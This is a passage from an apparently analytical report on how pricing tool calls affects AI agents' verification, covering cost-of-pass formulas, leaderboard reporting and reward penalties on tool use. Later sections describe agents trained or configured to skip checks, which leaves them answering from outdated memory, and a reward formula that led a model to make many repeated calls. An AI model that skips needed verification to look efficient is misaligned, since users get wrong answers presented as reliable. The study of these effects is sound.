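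An operator should calculate the convex hull from ordinary dollar costs and then mark its members on the logarithmic chart. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the origin can't appear on it, and mixtures of two agents lie on a curve instead of a straight line. Constructing the hull from straight lines on the logarithmic chart therefore gives an incorrect result.

### A row that others can re-price

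A leaderboard can publish the numbers that readers need to draw a frontier at their own prices, since it can't publish one for every set of prices. *BIABench* (Pan et al.) does much of this. It always reports token counts so that others can re-price a configuration, states whether each cost comes from bills or list prices, and records a missing tool count as missing instead of zero.

Their results also show that readers need separate figures for cached and uncached input, and averages instead of medians, to estimate the cost closely. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex used a median of 2,156,000 input tokens, including cached tokens, and 19,600 output tokens per run. At their list prices of $2 per million for uncached input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, those tokens could cost from $0.63 if all the input was cached to $4.51 if none was. The reported cost is $0.87.

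Claude Code's median token counts would cost at most $2.10 at list prices, but the billed cost was $4.75 per run. Pan and colleagues explain that Claude Code spreads a run over several sessions, and the user-side counts miss some of the usage. The bill is more reliable here, but nobody can re-price it from the published token counts.

Tool calls also need to be counted separately for each tool. Agentic-J, one of the *BIABench* agents, made a median of 108 tool calls per run. Charging one cent per call would add $1.08, but an audit of the logs found that agents used the network only to download software and, in two runs, to read documentation.

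A board can publish two dollar figures alongside the counts. The *Metrics* page of The Test Cabinet, a site that shows the resources agents' runs use, requires both a comparable cost at list prices and the amount charged. But when a harness reports its own cost, that figure fills both fields. If such a harness included search fees in its total, its comparable cost would cover more than that of a run priced from tokens alone. A board that counts tool fees should calculate the comparable cost the same way for every row.

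The following sample row uses the BATS data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | BATS with Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 100 searches and 100 pages |
| Benchmark | BrowseComp, 1,266 questions |
| Accuracy | 24.6%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 27% |
| Tokens per question | 321,000 uncached input, 393,000 cached input, 69,000 output |
| Paid calls per question | 87.3 search queries, 13.6 pages |
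| Tool prices | 0.1¢ per query, 0.1¢ per page |
| Date of prices | Not given |
| Token cost | About $1.00 |
| All-in cost | About $1.10 |
| All-in cost at low and high fees | About $1.05 and $2.01 |
| Pareto frontier | On it at both fees |
| Convex hull frontier | On it at both fees |

The accuracy interval is a rough calculation from the number of questions. The cached token count is larger than the input token count, so the input count must exclude cached tokens. The row's low fee uses Yen and colleagues' prices of 0.05 cents per search and 0.083 cents per page. Its high fee is one cent per search and one cent per page.

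For a reader who pays 0.3 cents per search and reads pages for free, the tool fees are 87.3 searches × 0.3 cents = 26 cents, and the total is about $1.26. If the model provider halves its token prices and the tool prices stay at their original level, the total falls to about 60 cents and the share of tool fees rises from 9% to 17%.

The date matters because break-even prices depend on token prices. If every token price on a board halves, so does every break-even price, and the plain agent with a limit of 10 would leave the hull at about $2.25 per 1,000 calls instead of $4.50. After an 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made for o3, it would leave at about $0.90. A search fee that had no effect on the old frontier could then change the new one.

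Beside the rows, the board can draw one frontier at the low fee and another at the high fee, and shade the area between them. It should also list the break-even prices within that range and name the configuration that joins or leaves the frontier at each. Without this list, readers would miss any configuration that is on the frontier only at prices in between, like the plain Pro agent at $3 per 1,000 calls.

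## Judging whether a verification call is worth its price

An agent that checks its answers usually costs more and scores higher than the same agent without the check. Both versions can then be on the Pareto frontier, so the frontier doesn't show which one to use. A buyer has to put a value on the extra accuracy and compare it with the price of the check. Cost-of-pass makes this comparison using the cost of a correct answer. A test based on the loss from a wrong answer can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same check.

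### The test under cost-of-pass

The metric comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. For an agent that costs *C* per attempt and has accuracy *A*, the cost-of-pass is *C*/*A*.

Suppose a check makes *n* calls at a price of *p* each, adds *t* in token cost and raises accuracy from *A* to *A* + *g*. It lowers the cost-of-pass if

(*C* + *np* + *t*) ÷ (*A* + *g*) < *C* ÷ *A*

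Multiplying both sides by *A*(*A* + *g*) and subtracting *AC* gives

*np* + *t* < *C* × *g* ÷ *A*

The left side is the price of the check, and the right side is the highest price worth paying for it. Dividing both sides by *C* shows that the check is worth its price only if it raises the cost by a smaller percentage than it raises accuracy.

A hypothetical agent costs 10 cents per question, and a hypothetical check adds four calls and 2 cents in tokens. For accuracy, this example uses the success rates that Kapoor and colleagues found in HAL's AssistantBench logs, 55.3% without a check and 76.7% with one. These rates are only illustrative here, because they don't show that checking caused the difference.

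The check can cost at most 10 × 21.4 ÷ 55.3 = 3.87 cents to be worthwhile. Tokens cost 2 cents, leaving 1.87 cents for four calls, or 0.47 cents each. By cost-of-pass, the check is therefore worthwhile at fees below about $4.70 per 1,000 calls, but not at $10, a common price for hosted search. On a leaderboard that counts only token costs, the check would count as worthwhile at any fee.

### The test when a wrong answer costs money

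Now suppose each wrong answer costs the user *L*, perhaps because someone has to find and correct it. Without the check, the expected cost of a question is *C* + (1 − *A*)*L*. With the check, it is *C* + *np* + *t* + (1 − *A* − *g*)*L*. The second is lower if

*np* + *t* < *g* × *L*

With *L* at $1, the example's check can cost up to 21.4 cents and still be worth running. It costs 6 cents at a fee of $10 per 1,000 calls, and would still be worth running at any fee below about $48.

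| Version | Cost per question | Cost-of-pass | Cost including errors at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.0¢ | 18.1¢ | 54.7¢ |
| Check, free calls | 12.0¢ | 15.6¢ | 35.3¢ |
| Check, $1 per 1,000 calls | 12.4¢ | 16.2¢ | 35.7¢ |
| Check, $10 per 1,000 calls | 16.0¢ | 20.9¢ | 39.3¢ |

Omitting the search fee understates the price of a verification call, and omitting the cost of errors understates its value. Either omission can reverse the conclusion about whether the call is worth its price. In this example, a leaderboard that counts only tokens reaches the same conclusion as the full calculation, but only because its two omissions cancel out. If the operator adds the fee but still ignores errors, the conclusion becomes wrong for a user who loses $1 on each error.

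The two tests agree when *L* equals *C*/*A*, which is 18 cents here. Using cost-of-pass amounts to assuming that a wrong answer costs the user only the price of retrying until an attempt succeeds. That is reasonable for a programming task with reliable tests, where a failure is obvious and the agent can retry. It is a poor assumption for a research question, where the user may not notice the error that the check is meant to find.

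Leaderboard operators can't know every user's *L*, but they can publish the break-even loss, (*np* + *t*) ÷ *g*. In the example, it is 9 cents if calls are free and 28 cents if they cost $10 per 1,000. The check is worth buying for a user who would lose more than the break-even amount on a wrong answer.

Some checks can only reject answers, not repair them, so they can't raise accuracy. They can still be useful if giving no answer does less harm than giving a wrong one. For this case, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) assigns a value *V* to each verified success and a loss *L* to each false pass, which is a failure reported as a success. The check's net value is *V* times the change in verified successes, plus *L* times the reduction in false passes, minus the added cost.

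For example, suppose a check costs 6 cents per question and, in every 100 answers, changes 15 wrong ones and two correct ones to "unknown". Accuracy falls by two points, so the check would worsen cost-of-pass even if it were free. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, losing the correct answers costs 0.4 cents per question, which brings the total cost to 6.4 cents. The check prevents 0.15 wrong answers per question, so it is worth buying if a wrong answer costs more than 6.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 43 cents. A leaderboard that scores abstentions and errors alike can't show this benefit.

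### HAL's runs with and without verification

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to look for verification in 1,634 transcripts from 36 pairings of model and scaffold. They compared success rates for runs with and without verification.

| Benchmark | What counted as verification | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Double-checking key results against an independent second source | 76.7% | 55.3% |
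| SciCode | Writing and passing at least one test of the agent's own | 50.2% | 26.9% |
| CORE-Bench | Producing the required output files before the final report | 30.0% | 26.5% |

The gaps don't measure what verification adds, because a stronger model may be more likely both to check its work and to get the answer right. AssistantBench runs were also limited to 20 steps, so easier questions may leave an agent more steps to check a second source.

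The definitions favour successful runs. On SciCode, an agent that wrote a test and failed it didn't count as verifying, so the verification group contains only agents whose code had already passed a test. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, producing the output files often means the agent got the code to run. The AssistantBench comparison leaves out runs in which the agent declined to answer, including any in which it declined because of what it found in a second source.

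Errors in the flags could also affect the gaps. Kapoor and colleagues read 31 runs flagged for verification on CORE-Bench and agreed with every flag. They did not report a similar test on the other two benchmarks, and they did not measure how many verifying runs the model had missed.

Only the AssistantBench figures involve cross-checking on the web, and those agents searched through a browser with no per-call fee. In SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents checked their work by running code or inspecting files. None of the three gaps therefore measures the benefit of a paid search.

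The verdict in the earlier example depends heavily on how much of the AssistantBench gap is a real effect.

| Accuracy gain from the check | Highest acceptable fee under cost-of-pass | Highest acceptable fee if an error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4 points, the whole gap | $4.70 per 1,000 calls | $48 per 1,000 calls |
| 10.7 points, half the gap | None, fails even with free calls | $22 per 1,000 calls |
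| 5.4 points, a quarter of the gap | None, fails even with free calls | $8 per 1,000 calls |

An operator can measure how checking actually affects accuracy by saving the agent's state when it drafts an answer and running two copies from that point. One submits the draft and the other checks it first. Both copies have the same question, model and history, so the average difference in accuracy comes from the check. Repeating each continuation several times reduces the effect of chance. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar replay as the way to find out whether fixing an agent's mistake would have made the run succeed, but they couldn't afford it.

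### What happens when researchers switch verification off

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which they switched off the separate verification module in their BATS system while keeping the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same tool limits. In this test, the system stopped as soon as the module accepted an answer. They used BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and HLE-Search, a set of 200 difficult academic questions that require searching.

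| Benchmark | Without verification | With verification | Relative gain | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.4% | 18.7% | 21% | About 42 of 1,266 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 37.7% | 39.1% | 4% | About 4 of 289 |
| HLE-Search | 22.0% | 23.0% | 5% | 2 of 200 |

The gain on BrowseComp is fairly convincing, but the other two gains amount to only a few questions. When Liu and colleagues also removed the planning module, verification still helped on the two BrowseComp sets but lowered accuracy on HLE-Search from 21.5% to 20.0%. They suggest that HLE-Search questions are shorter and give the verifier fewer details to check.

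Measured by cost-of-pass, verification on BrowseComp would be worth its price if it added less than 21% to the cost of a run. Liu and colleagues count the verification module's own tokens only for the full version of BATS, without early stopping. There, verification used 3% of the uncached input tokens, 17% of the output tokens and 19% of the cached tokens. Its share of the token cost must therefore lie between 3% and 19% whatever the token prices, or roughly 3 to 19 cents of the $1.00 spent per question.

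This doesn't include searches that the verifier triggers. The module can tell the agent to continue or to start again with a different approach, and Liu and colleagues don't separate the searches that follow from the other searches. On BrowseComp, the 21% limit is probably high enough to cover some of them. On the other two benchmarks, the limit is 4% or 5%, and the module's tokens alone could exceed it.

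Besides judging answers, the module that the test removes summarises the work so far and replaces the agent's long history with that summary. Some of the lost accuracy could come from losing these summaries.

A verifier can also save money by letting an agent stop early. On BrowseComp-ZH, BATS with early stopping reached just over 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, including tool fees. Majority voting over parallel runs cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar result. Liu and colleagues attribute the saving to the verifier's ability to stop the search, although BATS also plans differently. If a check costs less than the later work it saves, its net cost is negative, and any gain in accuracy is enough for it to pass both tests.

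However, stopping at the first accepted answer reduces accuracy. On BrowseComp, letting BATS make more attempts and choose among the accepted answers raised accuracy from 18.7% to 24.6%, so the verifier's approval clearly did not guarantee that an answer was correct.

### Comparing a check with more attempts

The money spent on a check could instead pay for another attempt at the question. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares these options on BrowseComp. It starts with several finished attempts per question, then uses further computation either for new attempts or for a verifier that searches for evidence about the existing answers.

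*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an apparent benefit can come from the extra attempts. The method splits a question into its requirements and searches for evidence on each one. It marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found, and chooses the candidate answer with the most supported requirements. It stops early if a candidate meets them all, and doesn't check the same answer twice.

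With GPT-5-mini on four search benchmarks, a single attempt averaged 59.2% accuracy, while FineVerify with four attempts averaged 67.4%. But choosing the attempt in which the model reported the most confidence, without any new evidence, gave 65.8%. The evidence checks therefore account for 1.6 of the 8.2 points gained. With Gemini 3 Flash, they account for 1.4 of 5.6 points.

If a wrong answer costs $1, an accuracy gain of 1.6 points is worth 1.6 cents per question. At the study's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, that pays for one search and leaves 0.6 cents for tokens. If a wrong answer costs $20, the same gain is worth 32 cents. Zhao and colleagues count both tokens and web searches and report that FineVerify costs only modestly more than choosing by confidence. FineVerify is cheaper and slightly more accurate than asking the model to combine the four answers.

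The small gain is also uncertain. On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify scored one point higher than selection by confidence, a difference of two questions out of 200. Zhao and colleagues found ten errors in those 200 questions and their official answers. They corrected the errors before scoring, but on an uncorrected benchmark an agent could lose credit for finding that the official answer lacks support.

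*Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports an even smaller gain from checking an agent's actions without new evidence. At each step, the agent proposed up to four actions and a second model chose one. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, moving from one proposal to four raised accuracy from 53.3% to 53.9%, which is one more correct answer out of 165. The cost per question rose from 52.1 to 69.1 cents, so cost-of-pass rose from $0.98 to $1.28. If the gain is real, the extra 17 cents per question is justified only when a wrong answer costs about $28 or more.

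### What another search adds

Several studies measure the value of an extra search, whether the agent uses it to find an answer or to check one. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) used the paired design described above in *SearchHorizonBench*. They saved an agent's history, then had one copy of the agent answer without searching further and let another make up to three more searches first. They ran each option several times on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

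On 400 test questions, allowing searches raised success from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. The paper converts tokens and correct answers to a common scale by dividing the price of tokens by the value of one more correct answer. In its example, tokens cost $1 per million and a correct answer is worth 20 cents, so the 4.2-point gain is worth 0.84 cents per question and the extra tokens cost 0.58 cents.

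That leaves 0.26 cents for search fees, which the paper's calculation omits. If the agent made one extra search per question, it would lose money at any fee above $2.60 per 1,000 searches. If a correct answer were worth $1, about 3.6 cents would be left for fees, enough for three searches at one cent each.

Cost-of-pass gives a very different result. Answering immediately costs about a tenth of a cent in tokens, or 0.15 cents per correct answer. With the searches, a correct answer costs 0.93 cents, even if the searches themselves are free. Searching therefore looks much worse on this metric, although almost anyone with a question worth 20 cents should choose it. Cost-of-pass gives almost no weight to avoiding an error when the base answer is very cheap.

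The gain also varies widely between questions. In a larger test of 1,632 questions, it averaged 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4. An agent that could predict which questions would benefit could pay for searches only on those, but the model's own forecasts of the gain were less accurate than assuming the average for every question. The best statistical predictor Ning and colleagues tried, trained on 1,100 questions, explained less than 1% of the variation.

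The value of better predictions was estimated by giving a selection rule free access to sample results for each question. The rule beat the best fixed policy by the equivalent of 2.5 correct answers per 100 questions, after token costs. At 20 cents per correct answer, this is worth about half a cent per question. A predictor that makes even one one-cent search to decide whether to search would cost more than that.

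Accuracy eventually levels off as searches increase. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. *Efficient Agents* shows a similar pattern on GAIA. Rewriting each query in five ways instead of three raised accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3%, but using ten versions left it at 53.3% and added 8 cents in tokens. If each version were a paid query at one cent, using ten instead of five would also add 5 cents in fees to every search step, with no measured gain in accuracy.

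When the OPPO team added Bing, Baidu and DuckDuckGo to an agent that used Google and Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.4%, while the token cost fell from 70.5 to 47.9 cents. The saving of 22.6 cents would pay for 22 extra searches at one cent each. But another table in the paper lists the original agent's cost as 52.1 cents, so the saving may be only 4.2 cents.

### Facts that may have changed

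A fresh search should be most useful when a model remembers an outdated fact, such as last year's price or a former office-holder. None of these experiments isolates that benefit. SearchHorizonBench uses fixed reference answers, so its gains come from facts the model lacked or couldn't connect, not from facts that changed after training.

The loss-based test can still show how likely a change has to be before a search pays. Suppose a model would otherwise answer from memory, and its memory was correct at the time of training. If the fact has since changed with probability *q*, and a search finds the current value with probability *r*, the accuracy gain is *q* × *r*. The search pays if

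*q* > (*np* + *t*) ÷ (*r* × *L*)

If a search costs one cent plus another cent in tokens and has a 90% chance of finding the current value, and each error costs $1, searching is worthwhile when the chance that the value has changed is above 2.2%. If the search fee is 0.1 cents and the token cost stays the same, the threshold is 1.2%. These figures are assumed, but they suggest that checking a current price or job title is usually worthwhile when errors are even moderately expensive.

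The calculation assumes a search never replaces a correct memory with a wrong result. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that search results can be outdated or inconsistent, and that small agents often rely too much on early results. If searches replaced 1% of correct memories with wrong results, the threshold at one cent per search would rise from 2.2% to 3.3%, about as much as it rises when the fee goes from 0.1 cents to one cent. A check for changes should therefore look at a page's date as well as its content.

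Searching for a stable fact is wasteful only if the model also knows it well. When Ning and colleagues asked an agent for Leonard Nathan's birthplace, it answered correctly in one of four runs without search and in all four with it. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such gains occur. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports an experiment in which web search improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims drawn from Wikipedia. This may be because models already know much of Wikipedia, while political claims more often need recent or obscure evidence.

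### When a check is wasted

A check can't correct more errors than the agent makes, so it is worth at most (1 − *A*) × *L*. In Ning and colleagues' tests, agents correctly answered more than 95% of questions that compare two subjects. If an error costs $1, even a perfect check of such an answer is worth less than 5 cents, so the 6-cent check in the earlier example would lose money.

Real checks miss some errors and introduce others. The accuracy gain can be written as

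*g* = (1 − *A*) × *d* × *r* − *A* × *h*

Here *d* is the share of wrong answers that the check detects, *r* is the share of those that the agent then corrects, and *h* is the share of correct answers that the check spoils. If the starting accuracy is 55.3%, a check that detects 60% of errors, leads the agent to correct 80% of those and spoils no correct answers would add about 21 points, roughly the AssistantBench gap.

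**Dependent sources.** Suppose the second source had copied the first for half of the errors this check would otherwise detect. The two would agree, the agent would keep its wrong answer, and the gain would fall to about 11 points. Under cost-of-pass, the check in the example would then fail even if the calls were free. The fee doesn't depend on whether the sources are independent, so a count of verification calls can't show how much evidence they provided. For example, ten news sites that repeat one press release provide much less evidence than ten independent sources.

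**Errors the check introduces.** If the same check made 5% of correct answers wrong, those errors would lower accuracy by 2.8 points. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a system that retrieved more passages only for claims on which its confidence was low, and the second retrieval helped on one set of claims and hurt on another. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, 16 second rounds raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6%, or six more correct verdicts. On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, which covers climate science, 17 second rounds lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 56.4%, or two fewer. The samples are too small to estimate either effect firmly, but the fees for the second rounds would have been about the same in both.

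In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the system reached 87.3% and 70.9% when given the correct evidence, so much of the remaining error came from retrieval. Another check with the same search method may return the same weak evidence. The paper also reports that small models tend to repeat nearly identical queries, and that forcing them to search more raises the cost without improving accuracy. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of verification in agent workflows, found that more expensive verifiers weren't always more accurate, and that redundant checks sometimes lowered accuracy by producing conflicting judgements.

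In one version of FineVerify, Zhao and colleagues gave requirements marked "not found" the same score as supported ones. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, only one point above its accuracy with a single attempt. The agent still made several attempts and searched for evidence, but the scoring rule removed almost all the benefit.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of checking an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The comparison uses AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent might send a payment or change a calendar. One method, ACCORD, looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold. The paper's own method, BlackSwan, lists specific ways the action could be wrong and then tests each one.

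With ACCORD, agents cost 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as without verification but didn't consistently complete more tasks. On the smallest model, the completion rate fell by 29%. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had covered the app where the error was, compared with 11% for BlackSwan. ACCORD also rejected an agent's final action slightly more often in successful tasks than in failed ones, while BlackSwan rejected it in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACCORD because its code wasn't public, so Oh and colleagues had to rebuild it from the description.

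BlackSwan's better checks were still expensive. On three of the four models, agents completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks at 1.5 to 9.4 times the token cost. BlackSwan would have a worse cost-of-pass on at least two of those models, where agents completed less than 1.5 times as many tasks. But AppWorld includes actions that an agent can't undo, and cost-of-pass counts a payment to the wrong person as an ordinary failed attempt. With the main model, BlackSwan raised completion on the harder tasks from 58.4% to 84.7%. If each failure cost $1, that gain would justify spending up to 26 cents more per task.

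## How agents and their developers respond when tool calls carry a price

The frontier calculations above hold each agent's number of calls fixed, but pricing calls can change how many an agent makes in its next run. A developer who wants a better rank can submit a configuration that searches less. The prompt can include the number of calls remaining, and training can reward the model for making fewer. Researchers have tested prompts and training in controlled experiments, but the evidence on how developers respond is indirect.

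### Telling the agent its budget

Budget Tracker, the add-on that Liu and colleagues tested, works entirely through text in the prompt. The agent starts with a prompt that describes its separate budgets for search queries and pages and gives advice for four levels of remaining budget.

| Budget left | Searches | Pages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Three to five varied queries at once | Up to two or three | Explore broadly |
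| 30% to 70% | Two or three precise queries | One or two | Fill gaps in the evidence |
| 10% to 30% | One narrow query | At most one | Verify one critical fact, or finish |
| Under 10%, or one budget at zero | One, only if essential | One, only if essential | Avoid the depleted tool |

The agent then reasons, makes a call and reads the results. After each result, the tracker adds a note with an instruction to make the best use of the remaining budget, and the agent has to justify its next choice of tool based on how much is left. If it is still uncertain and can't make another call, it should answer "None".

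In the BrowseComp results re-priced earlier, the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 was about as accurate as the plain agent with a limit of 100, but made 40.4% fewer searches and cost 31.3% less. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised searches per question from 7.87 to 8.48, pages per question from 0.60 to 1.09, and accuracy by 2.5 points. The plain agent had been leaving part of its allowance unused, and the tracker's note encourages the agent to use it.

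In other tests, the tracker sometimes reduced the number of calls and sometimes raised it. In the customer service test, it reduced calls at a limit of 10, but at a limit of 50 it raised them from 6.59 to 6.82 per task, and success rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. On 500 software repair tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 commands, the number of calls barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.7, but the share of tasks solved rose from 36.8% to 55.4%, so most of the benefit there came from using the calls better.

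The tracker counts tool calls, not their price, and its advice depends on the share of the budget that remains. With a limit of 100, an agent that made 14 searches, the plain agent's average, would have 86 left and never reach the level where the prompt suggests a single check. With a limit of 10, it would reach that level after two batches of four queries. The advice would be the same whether a search cost 0.1 cents or one cent. Because searches and pages have separate budgets, the agent also has no reason to replace an expensive page with a cheap search.

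A test of how agents respond to price would need to tell the agent the fees and, ideally, the cost of a wrong answer, because otherwise it can't judge whether a check is worth the fee. The test should probably also show a running total, since Liu and colleagues observe that models often underestimate how much they have used.

The instruction to answer "None" can also lower an agent's score. A benchmark that reports only accuracy scores "None" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. In Liu and colleagues' full BATS system, a separate model chooses the final answer and is instructed not to choose "None".

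### Planning around listed prices

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the price of every tool and requires them to complete a travel-planning task, such as choosing accommodation, by the cheapest route. Each task has a fixed series of steps. Basic tools perform one step each and cost between 15 and 25 units, drawn at random for every task. Composite tools perform several steps in a row and cost the sum of their parts plus a random amount, which can be negative. For example, if two basic tools cost 17 and 22 units, or 39 in total, a composite tool that replaces both saves money at 36 units and wastes it at 42.

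The table shows results for tasks with five steps and fixed prices. The greedy rule is a simple baseline that involves no language model.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exact cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% |
| Greedy rule | – | 10.8% |

GPT-5's second figure can exceed its first because an agent may call the right tools and still give the wrong final answer. GPT-4o completed about nine in ten tasks but found the cheapest route hardly more often than the greedy rule did. Its mistakes apparently cost little, though, since it overspent by an average of about 1.2 units on tasks where five basic tools would cost around 100.

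In the other part of the benchmark, conditions change during the task. The agent receives a notice if a tool stops working or the user's preferences change, but not if prices change or composite tools disappear. GPT-5 found the cheapest route in fewer than 75% of the hardest tasks with fixed prices, and in about 35% when prices changed. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may plan better. Search vendors rarely change their fees during a run, so the fixed-price results are closer to ordinary use.

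Every valid route in *CostBench* leads to the same answer, so the cheapest is always the right choice. The agent never has to decide whether to pay for a check that might change its answer, so the results show how well models compare prices but not whether a price makes an agent verify less.

### Training that charges for calls

Reinforcement learning uses a formula to reward each of a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-reward behaviour more common. If extra calls don't lower the reward, the model may learn to make far too many. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, one formula rewarded the calls that a question needed, and extra calls had no effect on the reward. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 were enough, and about half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of attempts it reached the call limit before answering. Other formulas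 also included precision, the share of calls that were needed, and brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

*OTC* (2025) rewards correct answers and efficient tool use together, and reports up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), *OTC* judges efficiency against the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. Suppose a model attempts a question four times, answering correctly with one search and with three, and incorrectly with none and with two. The reference is one search, so the attempt with three searches earns less than the attempt with one.

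The formula can count a useful check as surplus. If the longer attempt found the answer with its first search and confirmed it with the other two, those two count as surplus because a shorter attempt was also correct. Training will keep the habit of checking only if attempts without a check are wrong often enough.

A simplified formula shows how often that is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 without a check and a smaller amount *e* with one, while a wrong answer earns nothing. If the check raises accuracy from *A* to *A* + *g*, it increases the average reward when

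(*A* + *g*) × *e* > *A*

With *A* at 70% and *g* at 10 points, *e* must be above 0.875. With *A* at 95% and *g* at one point, *e* must be above 0.99. A formula that deducts 5% for the check would therefore favour checking in the first case and discourage it in the second. As with cost-of-pass, the result doesn't depend on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

The measure researchers use to judge these methods has a related weakness. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, the conference paper on OTC's method, defines *tool productivity* as the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. In the BrowseComp results in the frontier section, the plain agent with a limit of 10 gets about 1.2 correct answers per 100 calls, and BATS gets about 0.24. The plain agent's score is five times as high, although BATS answers more than twice as many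 questions correctly.

Several later methods try to avoid penalising calls that a question needs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that uniform penalties may discourage tool use on hard questions. During training, its model attempts questions both with and without tools to learn where tools make a difference. *LightSearcher* (2025) compares each attempt with the fewest calls that produced a correct answer to the same question earlier in training. This comparison has the same difficulty as OTC with searches that confirm an answer.

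*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls above an allowance. The penalty is

−α × max(0, *n* − *B*) ÷ *B*

where *n* is the number of calls, *B* is the allowance and α sets the strength. With an allowance of four, the fourth call is free and the fifth costs a quarter of α. A separate part of the reward falls if the model leaves out a call that the task needs. A developer who wanted to preserve verification could include it in the allowance.

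*LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards tool calls instead of penalizing them. Each call adds 0.5% to the reward for accuracy, up to 15% at 30 calls, and an answer that earns no accuracy reward gets no bonus. This encourages checking, but a pointless search earns the same bonus as a useful one.

Large reductions in calls are therefore possible, but the published results give little information about which calls were cut. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) reports 72.07% fewer tool calls than the average of its comparison methods and a 22.27% improvement in performance. The two figures come from different rewards, so they don't show that one agent achieved both. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the problem, reports more than 3.6 times OTC's tool productivity on a set of competition maths problems. The comparison allowed only one call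 per problem, so agents couldn't use a second call to check the result of the first.

*KnowGPO* (2026) examines where the savings came from. On questions that only the KnowGPO agent solved, it took 9.83 search turns, compared with 11.55 for an agent trained with a standard method. It took 10.36 turns on questions that only the other agent solved, and 10.85 on questions that neither solved. This is fairly good evidence that the agent hadn't simply learned to stop early, although the breakdown doesn't separate verification from other searches.

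Training also fixes the trade-off between calls and accuracy in advance. *CARE-PO* points out that OTC and a similar method each produce a single balance, and that changing it requires retraining. If a search vendor cut its fee from one cent to 0.1 cents, an agent trained this way would still search as little as before. It would also search as often for a user who loses 10 cents on an error as for one who loses $100.

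### When the remembered answer is out of date

The most useful test of a penalty on tool calls would use questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained. A model that has learned to search less might answer these from memory and be wrong. No one appears to have published such a test on an agent trained with this penalty.

Old training data could make the problem worse. *SearchGym* (2026) used a language model to audit the questions used to train Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, and found that 12.75% had time-sensitive answers that were out of date. For example, the expected answer to a question about the rank of India's economy is "seventh". An agent that searched and reported the current rank would get no reward, while one that repeated the old rank would get full credit. Charging for the search would further discourage the agent from searching.

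Agents can neglect such checks even when they are not charged for searching. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on deaths and departures from office that occurred after the models' training data ended. Direct questions asked whether a person was still alive or in office. Indirect questions asked for recommendations for which that person would have been an obvious choice, such as British computer scientists to write a foreword. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person every time it answered without searching. If the model then left the person out when it could search, that was good evidence that it had found the news.

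When asked directly at high reasoning effort, agents were right about at least 96.5% of deaths in nearly every configuration. With indirect questions and each provider's own search, accuracy on deaths fell by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. For departures from office, it fell by 15.0 and 18.7 points, respectively. In a second set-up with the same search tool for all models, failure to check explained more than 75% of the errors about deaths in 13 of 15 configurations.

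Developers can lower a model's reasoning effort to save money, and in this test doing so had a large effect on how often models searched. At low effort in the shared set-up, GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of the questions about deaths, and its accuracy was 34.0 to 52.5 points below that of the open-weight models. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and was the most accurate model. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 23% of these questions even at high effort, and had the lowest accuracy. When it searched as often as the other models, it was nearly as accurate as they were.

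Phukan and colleagues show that a cheaper setting can sharply reduce checking. They didn't vary a search fee or a training penalty, so they can't show that cost pressure caused the missing checks. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp may not detect the reduced checking, because their questions state what the agent has to find.

### Whether ranking by cost rewards skipped checks

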